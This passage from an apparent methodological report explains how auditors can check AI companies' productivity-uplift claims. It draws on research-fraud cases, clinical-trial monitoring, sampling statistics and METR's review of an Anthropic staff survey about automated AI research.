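This only works if the clock counts working time the same way in both arms. If an AI agent keeps saving code while the engineer is at lunch, the clock counts too many hours in the AI arm, and honest records look as though someone shortened them. The auditor should calibrate the clock on a few dozen sessions in each arm, for example by comparing it with screen recordings.

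### LaCour's canvassing study

Two scandals show what can happen when nobody traces data back to their origin. In December 2014, *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour, a doctoral student at UCLA, and Donald Green, a professor at Columbia. They reported that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser made voters feel warmer towards gay people, and that the change lasted for over a year.

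David Broockman and Joshua Kalla launched a pilot in May 2015 to extend LaCour's work. Far fewer people answered their survey than LaCour had reported, so they contacted the firm they believed had run his. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) reports that the firm said it knew nothing of the project, had never employed anyone by the name they gave, and lacked the capacity for much of what LaCour's paper described.

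The same day, Broockman and Kalla re-examined the data, which LaCour had posted online. Voters had supposedly rated their feelings towards gay people from 0 to 100 in several rounds. The first-round ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those in a 2012 national survey, although LaCour had described two separate samples from Los Angeles County. Later ratings looked like the first ones with random noise added. People answering such questions favour round numbers, and in one control group 231 of 1,203 voters chose exactly 50 in the first round, but only 34 of 1,039 did in the next. Broockman and colleagues stressed that no single irregularity was conclusive, but a simple simulation that added noise to the national survey reproduced the patterns almost exactly.

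An auditor can look for similar patterns in an uplift study. Engineers who log their own time also tend to enter round numbers, and cutting every entry by 18% would turn eight hours into 6.56. The test mostly catches careless tampering, because someone who alters the entries can round them again.

The decisive evidence came from asking where the data originated. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour*, UCLA wanted any proof that the study had taken place, such as a file on LaCour's computer or an invoice from the company that had supposedly supplied the participants. In a letter to *Science* quoted in Spokane Public Radio's *An Author Of Paper About Changing Minds On Gay Marriage Seeks Retraction* (2015), Green wrote that nobody could trace the data to a source file at Qualtrics, the online survey service. LaCour claimed he had deleted the file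 by accident, but a Qualtrics representative examined the account and found no evidence of a deletion. LaCour also declined to give his adviser the respondents' contact details.

*Science* retracted the paper over LaCour's objection. According to *Editorial retraction* (McNutt, 2015), LaCour's lawyer confirmed that respondents never received the cash payments the paper described and that its statement about funding was untrue. Checking invoices or bank records would have exposed both false claims before publication.

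Green had analysed only the cleaned datasets that LaCour posted. He called his failure to verify the original Qualtrics data "a serious mistake", according to Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025). He now has teams rather than individuals collect and analyse data, with date-stamped materials and code that runs from the basic inputs to final results.

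Reading the paper's conclusion sceptically would have done little to reveal that the result was invented, because an invented result can be close to the truth. Broockman and Kalla later ran a real study in South Florida and found that ten-minute conversations could substantially reduce prejudice against transgender people. An invented uplift of 20% would also seem plausible.

### Toner-Rodgers and the materials laboratory

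The other scandal concerned a paper on AI and productivity that Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted in November 2024. He described an AI tool that a large, unnamed company had supposedly given to 1,018 materials scientists. He claimed that the tool increased discoveries, patents and prototypes, and that the scientists who were already the most successful got most of the benefit. Witnesses cited the paper in Congress before any journal had published it.

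In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and had asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It gave no details of its review because of student privacy laws.

Much of what is publicly known about the case comes from *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, by the Wall Street Journal reporters Dugan and Lahart. The computer scientist Charles Elkan raised concerns about the study in January 2025 without seeing any data. He knew of only two US materials companies, 3M and Corning, that employed as many scientists as the paper described, and he wondered why a company with such a valuable tool would keep quiet about it. The blog post *ai materials and fraud oh my* went through a slightly longer list of candidates and found none that fitted the paper's description well.

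3M and Corning both told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers. He told fellow students that the data were real but that he had faked a data-use agreement after the company wanted to pull out. Even if that is true, the document that should have established the data's source was forged. He had also apparently registered the domain corningresearch.com, which he could have used to create convincing company email addresses. Anyone confirming a source should therefore find the contact details independently.

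The drafts also contained warning signs. The number of teams the scientists worked in fell from 421 in the April 2024 draft to 221 in the September draft. A change like that can have an innocent cause, such as a new definition of a team, but someone who had kept dated copies could at least have asked about it.

An auditor that works in the developer's offices is unlikely to be shown an entirely invented study, because it assigns the tasks and can meet the engineers. But someone could still give it a file prepared for the audit instead of the original records. The auditor should ask staff to open the system where each hour was first logged, and confirm what it can with people outside the company. If the developer rents computing power or uses an outside code-hosting service, the supplier's records would be especially valuable.

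### What full checking finds in clinical trials

Medical researchers have long checked trial records one by one through *source data verification*, in which a monitor visits the hospital and compares the trial's data with patients' medical records. The review *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* cites estimates that this accounts for 25% to 40% of a trial's costs and 46% of monitors' time on site.

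The checks usually find few errors. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* describes a trial with 1,111 participants during the Covid pandemic. At a funder's request, monitors went back over 340,532 data fields from about a third of the patients and found errors in 1,234 fields (0.36%).

*The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* describes a trial in which verification was slow and expensive and changed none of the main conclusions. But it uncovered CT scan data that were missing from the trial's records and affected a secondary outcome. The paper suggests that a good system for tracking missing scans would probably have been enough. An assignment list can likewise reveal missing tasks without anyone checking the rest.

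The cancer trial is an imperfect guide to an uplift study because the incentives differ. The trial was academic and did not pay hospitals for each patient they enrolled, and the paper notes that there was "no obvious incentive for fraud". A developer that is close to a safety threshold or about to sell shares clearly has an incentive for fraud.

The case against checking everything is stronger for honest mistakes. *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* argues that random errors hardly bias a large enough randomized trial, because they affect both arms alike. If engineers in the invented study misjudged their hours at random, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, the standard error of the study's estimate would rise only from 0.071 to 0.074, even though that is a lot of error for a single task. The auditor should therefore look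 for errors that differ between the arms rather than spend days correcting small mismatches.

Checking every record can distract monitors from larger problems. Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, write that monitors who concentrated on formal verification often lost sight of systematic problems in how a trial was run. In their randomized comparison, monitoring adapted to each trial's risks did no worse than extensive visits. In an uplift study, an auditor could likewise match 800 tickets to 800 time logs and miss that engineers in the no-AI arm were routinely asking colleagues to consult the chatbot for them.

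*Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* reports that monitors feared missing systematic errors when they made fewer and shorter visits. A uniform cut of 18% in the AI arm is an error of this kind. The paper recommends central checks of the data to complement the visits.

### Choosing the sample

For the invented study, the auditor should combine three checks. A program compares all 800 records with the assignment list and the independent clock. People then examine 57 records drawn at random, and about 40 others that look suspicious or would influence the result most. At 45 minutes per record, examining these 97 or so records takes about 73 hours, compared with 600 hours for all 800.

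Targeting suspicious records can be much more efficient than sampling at random. Suppose somebody divided the times of 40 randomly chosen AI-arm tasks by 7.4. The 40 fastest tasks in that arm would then include about 24 of the altered records, whereas 40 records drawn at random from the whole study would include only about two. But if somebody altered the 40 slowest tasks, none of them would be among the fastest, and the auditor would depend on the clock and the random sample to find them. The auditor should also target unusually long no-AI tasks, entries edited after they were first logged, and records where the clock differs greatly from the engineer's account. If the developer would benefit from a low figure, the auditor should target slow AI-arm tasks and fast no-AI tasks instead.

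The plan has to define the sample exactly. *Ensuring trial conduct is consistent with trial design* warns that even an instruction to verify 20% of the data on secondary outcomes is ambiguous, because a monitor could check every such outcome for a fifth of the patients or check a fifth of the outcomes. In the invented study, the unit should be the task. For each sampled task, the auditor checks who did it, which tools they used, when they started, when the reviewer approved it and how many hours of work it took.

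The developer can know the size of the random sample in advance, but not which tasks will be in it. The auditor should draw the tasks after the data are locked, using the randomness beacon so that nobody can accuse it of picking easy ones. Until the data are locked, the auditor should also keep its rules for flagging suspicious records secret. Brundage and colleagues also want audit criteria protected against gaming.

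### When a record does not match

Most mismatches will have an ordinary explanation. Broockman told Retraction Watch that he would not put fraud among the five main reasons academic research falls short of the truth, and Kalla considers sloppiness the bigger problem. The auditor should first ask the engineer about the mismatch in private, with the code history open. She may remember that she paired with a colleague that day or left the timer running overnight.

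The auditor then has to estimate how many records in the whole study are false. If three of the 57 randomly chosen records are false, the best estimate is 42 of 800, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10 to 115. That range is too wide to use for correcting the result, so the auditor should extend the random sample. The auditor cannot use the suspicious records for this estimate, because it chose them for being unusual.

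The direction of the errors is often more informative than their number. Honest mistakes should make AI look better about as often as they make it look worse, so six unrelated mistakes would all err in the same direction only 1 time in 32. Such a pattern would not prove that anyone cheated, since a faulty timer in one coding tool could also produce it. The auditor should publish the number of records it checked in each arm, the number that did not match, and the direction of each error. If the errors are lopsided, it should withhold approval of the estimate until the developer has explained why.

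## Verifying a study that has already been run

Spot checks are easiest when the auditor has held the assignment list from the start. But a developer may call in an auditor only once it has a figure to publish, and investors or regulators may ask about a figure that has been public for months. In either case, the auditor must rely on *after-the-fact verification*, checking a finished study from the evidence it left.

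How much the auditor can verify depends mostly on the design of the study. The table covers six kinds of evidence. (*Telemetry* is data that software records automatically while people use it.)

| Evidence | What the auditor can recompute | What other records can corroborate | What nobody can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-flag experiment with a stored formula | Every assignment, the missing records and the estimate | Whether people had the AI access they were meant to have, from usage logs | Whether the developer first tried other formulas, samples or outcomes |
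| Other randomized trial | The estimate, using the assignments the developer recorded | Whether the arms had similar forecasts and past work | Proof that chance made the assignments and that nobody foresaw them |
| Staggered rollout | Each team's output before and after it got AI | The dates of access, from permission logs | The reasons for the order, unless somebody wrote them down |
| Before-and-after telemetry | Counts of code, tasks or sessions | Whether the work took place, from code history | What people would have produced without AI |
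| Model-rated logs | The ratings, if the developer kept the logs, the instructions and the exact model | Whether people or another model give the same ratings | Work that nobody logged |
| Staff survey | Totals and medians, from the individual answers | Who received the survey, and its exact wording | What staff would have answered to a better question at the time |

### Assignments that an auditor can recompute

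Software companies often test a feature on some users before releasing it to everyone. They turn the feature on or off for each user with a *feature flag*, which an AI company could use to give half its engineers a new model. A typical flag system joins the experiment's name to the user's ID, hashes the result, and converts the hash into a number from 0 to 99. Users assigned a number below 50 get the feature.

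The same inputs always give the same number, so an auditor can repeat the calculation a year later. Suppose the developer in the invented study had assigned its 800 tasks with a flag and no auditor. With the formula, the experiment's name and a list of all eligible tasks from the work tracker, a later auditor could recompute every task's arm and compare it with the study file. If somebody had swapped the labels of ten slow tasks in the AI arm and ten fast ones in the no-AI arm, 20 labels would not match. If somebody had deleted 30 slow tasks from the study file, the auditor could still find their task numbers in the tracker and use the formula to compute their arms.

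The developer chooses the experiment's name, however, and every name produces a different set of assignments. With a fixed list of tasks, it could try new names until it got assignments it liked. The auditor should check the code history to see when the developer fixed the name. If that was before engineers wrote the task tickets, nobody could have chosen the name for the assignments it gave those tasks.

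If an auditor can use a formula to recompute which arm a ticket was assigned to, an engineer could have computed it in advance. The tracker may show whether anyone did, for example if engineers closed tickets and reopened them under new numbers until they got the AI arm.

If the developer used an ordinary random number generator and did not save the seed, the auditor can only check whether the assignment to arms looks random. If a developer makes 100 draws and keeps the most favourable, the arms' average forecasts typically end up 2.5 standard errors apart. A single honest draw produces a gap that large only about once in 80 times. A wide gap is therefore a reason for suspicion, but a narrow one is weaker evidence of honesty, because the developer may have chosen the draw using something other than the forecasts.

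Feature-flag systems usually keep an entry for every experiment, including those stopped early. The auditor should ask for a list of all experiments that changed engineers' access to AI. If the company never set up a register of studies, this list is probably the closest thing it has to one.

### Choices that leave no trace

An auditor cannot tell from the data whether the developer chose its hypothesis, sample and exclusions before or after seeing the results. Suppose the developer says it always meant to drop tasks of more than 40 hours. An email dated before the study would support this. Without such evidence, the auditor cannot tell whether the developer planned the rule or an analyst tried ten rules and kept the most favourable.

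Database logs, saved code and old messages may reveal analyses that the developer did not report. But finding none is weak evidence that none were run, because an analyst can export the data once and run the other analyses on a laptop.

The auditor can instead test how much the choices of analysis affect the result. It lists the reasonable options for each choice, runs every combination and publishes the full range of estimates. Statisticians call this a *multiverse analysis*. Three outcomes, four exclusion rules, two ways of treating unfinished tasks and two statistical models give 48 estimates. If these range from a saving of 15% to one of 24%, the developer's 20% is a fair summary, whatever its reasons for choosing that version. If most are near zero, readers should not rely on the 20%. The auditor should list its options before it opens the data. Otherwise it, like the developer, will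 be tempted to choose them for the results they give. The analysis can include only the people and outcomes that were recorded.

A strong result is also harder to find by luck. The invented study's estimate is 3.1 standard errors from zero. If AI made no difference, a developer would need about 740 independent analyses for a 50% chance of finding so large a saving. It would need only 34 to find a saving that just passes the usual significance test, with a p-value of 0.04. These figures account only for luck, and an exclusion rule that removes more slow tasks from one arm than from the other can produce a strong result at the first attempt.

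### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

METR's review of an Anthropic survey illustrates what an outsider can and cannot discover when a company has set no controls in advance.

Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate AI research. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a score below 0.6 on one internal set of research tasks would have let the company rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. The model scored 0.613, so Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule this out, though the score did not prove that the model could do the job. The model had also reached or approached the top score on most tasks in another internal set.

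Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey. The company asked 16 technical employees whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and *scaffolding* (the software that lets a model act on its own). It reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of the 16 respondents had at first chosen something other than the lowest option. Anthropic messaged these five directly and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Four ended up choosing the lowest option. The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the response as a no because the respondent "was clearly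 answering something different".

Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could only lower the apparent risk. If two of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have asked them to reconsider. METR added that employees may feel more pressure to be reassuring in a conversation than in a questionnaire. It had no reason to believe this had happened, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

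METR saw a more serious problem with the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as 16 who put it at 1%, although estimates of 45% would be a reason for alarm. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The wording may also have pushed staff towards a low answer. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the company's main inputs for ruling in or ruling out ASL-4, a stricter tier in its safety rules. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". It also referred to "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but Anthropic left out the word "modest" in its public report. This made the finding sound slightly stronger, because a model that falls short with modest improvements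 might succeed with large ones.

Sixteen answers are few, even if the questions are perfect. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees holds a view, up to 17% of all staff could still hold it, at 95% confidence. Anthropic chose its sample deliberately rather than at random, including people from infrastructure and maintenance roles to make the group more representative. The group's estimates of their own productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic described these estimates as more modest than those from earlier surveys of heavy users, which suggests that the choice of respondents can influence the result.

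METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

METR also thought that Anthropic had asked about too narrow a danger. Progress could speed up enormously without full automation, for example if AI carried out and analysed every experiment while people only set the direction. The equivalent mistake in an uplift study would be choosing the wrong estimand.

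METR expected Anthropic to correct two of the faults by disclosing that one respondent had never directly answered and by restoring the word "modest". Under METR's proposed wording, 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up, and one did not directly answer. This would correct the count but would not show how the 16 would have answered a neutral question with finer options. Controls set in advance could have addressed most of the problems.

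| Fault | Control that would have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Counting a missing answer as a no | A registered rule for missing data, applied by the auditor to the raw answers |
| Following up only the answers that implied risk | A plan that requires the same follow-up with everyone, preferably by the auditor |
| A lowest option of "under 50%" | The auditor's approval of the questionnaire, and a decision rule that states how low a probability counts as safe |
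| A leading title and leading questions | The auditor's approval of the wording |
| Leaving out "modest" | The auditor's comparison of the published claim with the registered question |
| Few respondents, whom the company selected | A registered sample size, and a random draw by the auditor from the staff list |
| Poorly calibrated answers | None of the controls on a survey; somebody has to measure the work itself |

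Some of these faults became known only because Anthropic cooperated. The company had disclosed the five follow-ups when it released the model, but METR learned about the missing answer from correspondence with Anthropic.

### What a larger survey can and cannot add

Anthropic later polled a much larger group, 130 employees across its research teams, in March 2026. The estimate of a fourfold gain in output came from this poll, in which employees compared working with Claude Mythos Preview to working without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

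A sample of 130 largely avoids the problem of small numbers. The auditor would still want the list of everyone who received the poll, because those who ignored it may differ from those who answered. Suppose 200 people received it, and the 70 who did not reply had all gained less than anyone who replied. The median for all 200 would then be about the 30th lowest of the 130 answers, rather than the 65th.

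A larger sample doesn't make people better judges of their own speed. METR surveyed technical workers about the value of AI, asking in several ways and comparing the answers. It removed only 3% of respondents for poor data quality, but consistent answers can still be wrong. METR therefore looked at the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

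This is a small spot check. A developer's auditor, which can also see unpublished work, could do it much better. The auditor should choose some respondents at random too, because people with extreme answers are the most likely to be wrong.

METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey. METR suspects they remembered how much engineers in its first experiment had overestimated AI's help, and lowered their own estimates to correct for it. They may also have corrected too much, or done work that AI helps with less.

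METR advises AI companies to ask managers or productivity researchers about the value of the work instead of its speed. This may produce better-grounded answers, though managers at a company that sells AI have their own reasons to want a particular figure. METR also asked people how much pay they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary, which METR considers weak evidence, partly because the benefit of an employee's extra output goes mostly to the employer. It suggests that future surveys take the tools away from some respondents for a month, so that respondents have a reason to answer truthfully.

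### Counting code

If the code history distinguishes Claude's changes from engineers' changes, an auditor can check Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. But that share doesn't measure speed. If an engineer writes the same 20 lines a day as before and Claude adds 80 lines that nobody needed, Claude's share is 80% even though the company has gained nothing.

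Output per engineer is closer to an uplift figure. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but in one place its article gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. Output had already begun to rise in 2025, so the two baselines should give different factors. An auditor with the code history could quickly calculate both.

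The earlier years provide some evidence that AI caused the increase. Code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose once Claude could run code itself, and rose faster once it could work alone for longer. A general upward trend would have been visible before that. The auditor still cannot tell how much code the engineers would have merged in 2026 if the company had the same staff, products and computing power but no AI. Anthropic calls the factor of eight "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

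Kwa's simplest estimate of researchers' productivity, 2.83, is the square root of the eightfold increase in lines of code. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If Claude needs twice as many lines as a person for the same task, the eightfold increase is really fourfold, and the same calculation gives 2. The auditor can test this assumption by asking reviewers to compare a random sample of old and new code changes without telling them the dates.

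In Anthropic's most striking example, from April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. An auditor should be able to check both numbers in the company's logs. The engineer in charge also estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the work, but an auditor can't check that estimate. Nobody would have spent four years on it, so this is time saved on a new task, which can be far larger than the value gained.

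A larger sample does not make telemetry a controlled study. One telemetry study (He et al., July 2026) had 802 programmers but no randomized control group. A sample of that size reduces chance error, but it does not correct for the reasons some programmers use AI more than others, or for other changes that happened while they were adopting it.

### Logs rated by a model

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic used its own models to rate internal records, such as Slack messages, on this scale.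 The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and by then more than 90% was at AL3 or AL4.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done, so a task can move from AL3 to AL4 without taking any less time. The auditor would also have to establish how the index weights a five-minute fix against a month-long project.

Small rating errors could matter a great deal, because so much of the work is just below the line. Suppose that the model wrongly moved one in ten AL3 tasks up to AL4, and made no other mistakes. If *t* is the true share at AL4, and 90% of the work belongs at AL3 or AL4, then

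*t* + 0.1 × (0.90 − *t*) = 0.26, so *t* ≈ 0.19

If the model wrongly moved up one in five, the true share would be only 10%. The February records offer a partial test, because if AL3 work was already common then, errors on this scale would have pushed the February figure well above 1%.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The same risk affects other Anthropic figures. For example, a Claude model judged whether coding sessions had succeeded, and put the success rate on the most open-ended tasks at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic warns that changes in the workload can also shift this rate temporarily.

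Claude also judged a comparison of research decisions, in which Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time. The company had deliberately selected 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It disclosed this and did not present the result as a fair comparison. Without that disclosure, an auditor with only the 129 transcripts could easily have missed the selection.

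OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it, and Help Net Security reported that they had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. An auditor could recount those interventions from the logs and check whether OpenAI defined success consistently. But the auditor could not tell from successful runs how long the researchers would have taken on their own, or whether correcting the agent saved them time.

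### Asking another company's model

An auditor can use a different company's model to rate the same logs. Anthropic is unlikely to send its Slack messages to a competitor, but it could run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own machines. The auditor should write the instructions, shuffle the records from February and August together, and remove the dates. The same model then rates both months, so a change of rater cannot explain the rise.

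With 400 randomly drawn records from August, the 95% interval around a share of 26% would run from about 22% to 30%, which is narrow enough to distinguish 26% from the 19% in the example above.

Agreement between two models would be reassuring, but they may make the same mistakes. Both might credit Claude with leading a task because it wrote most of the messages, even though an engineer had settled the approach in a conversation that nobody recorded. Engineers also write down less when they expect Claude to handle the details. The auditor therefore needs people to rate some of the records too, including a random sample of those on which the models agree. It should also ask the engineers who did the work, before they forget, what is missing from the logs.

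### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled

Anthropic's claims about its overall pace depend on comparisons over time. In February 2026, Anthropic said with low confidence that progress had been relatively steady over the past year or so. In April, it found no lasting doubling of its pace due to AI. METR's assessment that the pace had roughly doubled came out in November and used data up to late October, so all three statements could have been right when they were made.

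An auditor can recompute a trend from old test scores, but the result depends on where the auditor assumes the trend changed. Anthropic published several versions of this calculation for Mythos Preview. The company's models were improving 1.86 times as fast as before if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it came with the next version, Opus 4.6. Only the second figure exceeds a threshold of two. A plan written in 2025 could have specified the method in advance, but an auditor that arrives later can only publish both figures and explain how few models the steeper trend depends on.

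Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. METR said this might overstate the acceleration, because the gain may be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a model can grade, or because Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. An auditor could investigate the second possibility by retesting the older models with current tools, if the company has kept those models.

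The cause of the trend is harder to establish than the trend itself. According to Chan and Huamani, METR could "confidently" rule out growth in the computing power used for training, which removes one alternative to its view that AI caused most of the trend. Other researchers cannot easily test that view because Anthropic cut so much from the report. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and promised a report with the company's own analysis. If Anthropic wants outsiders to be able to check its own report, it could at least let a second auditor rerun METR's calculations on the unredacted data.

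### Outages and pauses

An outage can give the auditor an unplanned comparison. If the coding assistant fails on a Tuesday afternoon, all the engineers lose it at once, and none of them chose that time to suit their work. The auditor can take the outage times from the incident log and compare output during outages with output at the same hours in other weeks.

A single outage rarely proves much. Suppose that the engineers in the invented study usually merge 100 code changes in an afternoon, with a standard deviation of 20 from one afternoon to the next. If AI saves 20% of the time, losing it should cost them about 20 changes, which is no more than the ordinary variation. To detect the loss with 80% power, the auditor would need

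(2.8 × 20 / 20)² ≈ 8

outages, even if it knew the normal average exactly.

Outages are not entirely random, because services tend to fail when many people are using them. During an outage, some engineers will switch to another company's model. Others will catch up on their reading and merge the delayed changes later, so the auditor should also look at the following days. Like a planned day without AI, an outage shows only the immediate loss in productivity.

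A pause in training makes a worse comparison because researchers have fewer experiments to run, so their output can fall even if they keep all their AI tools. OpenAI paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face, as Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

A company that withdraws an internal model for safety reasons could learn much more by restoring access team by team, in an order set by a stored formula. An auditor could later recompute the order and compare the teams that got the model early with those still waiting.
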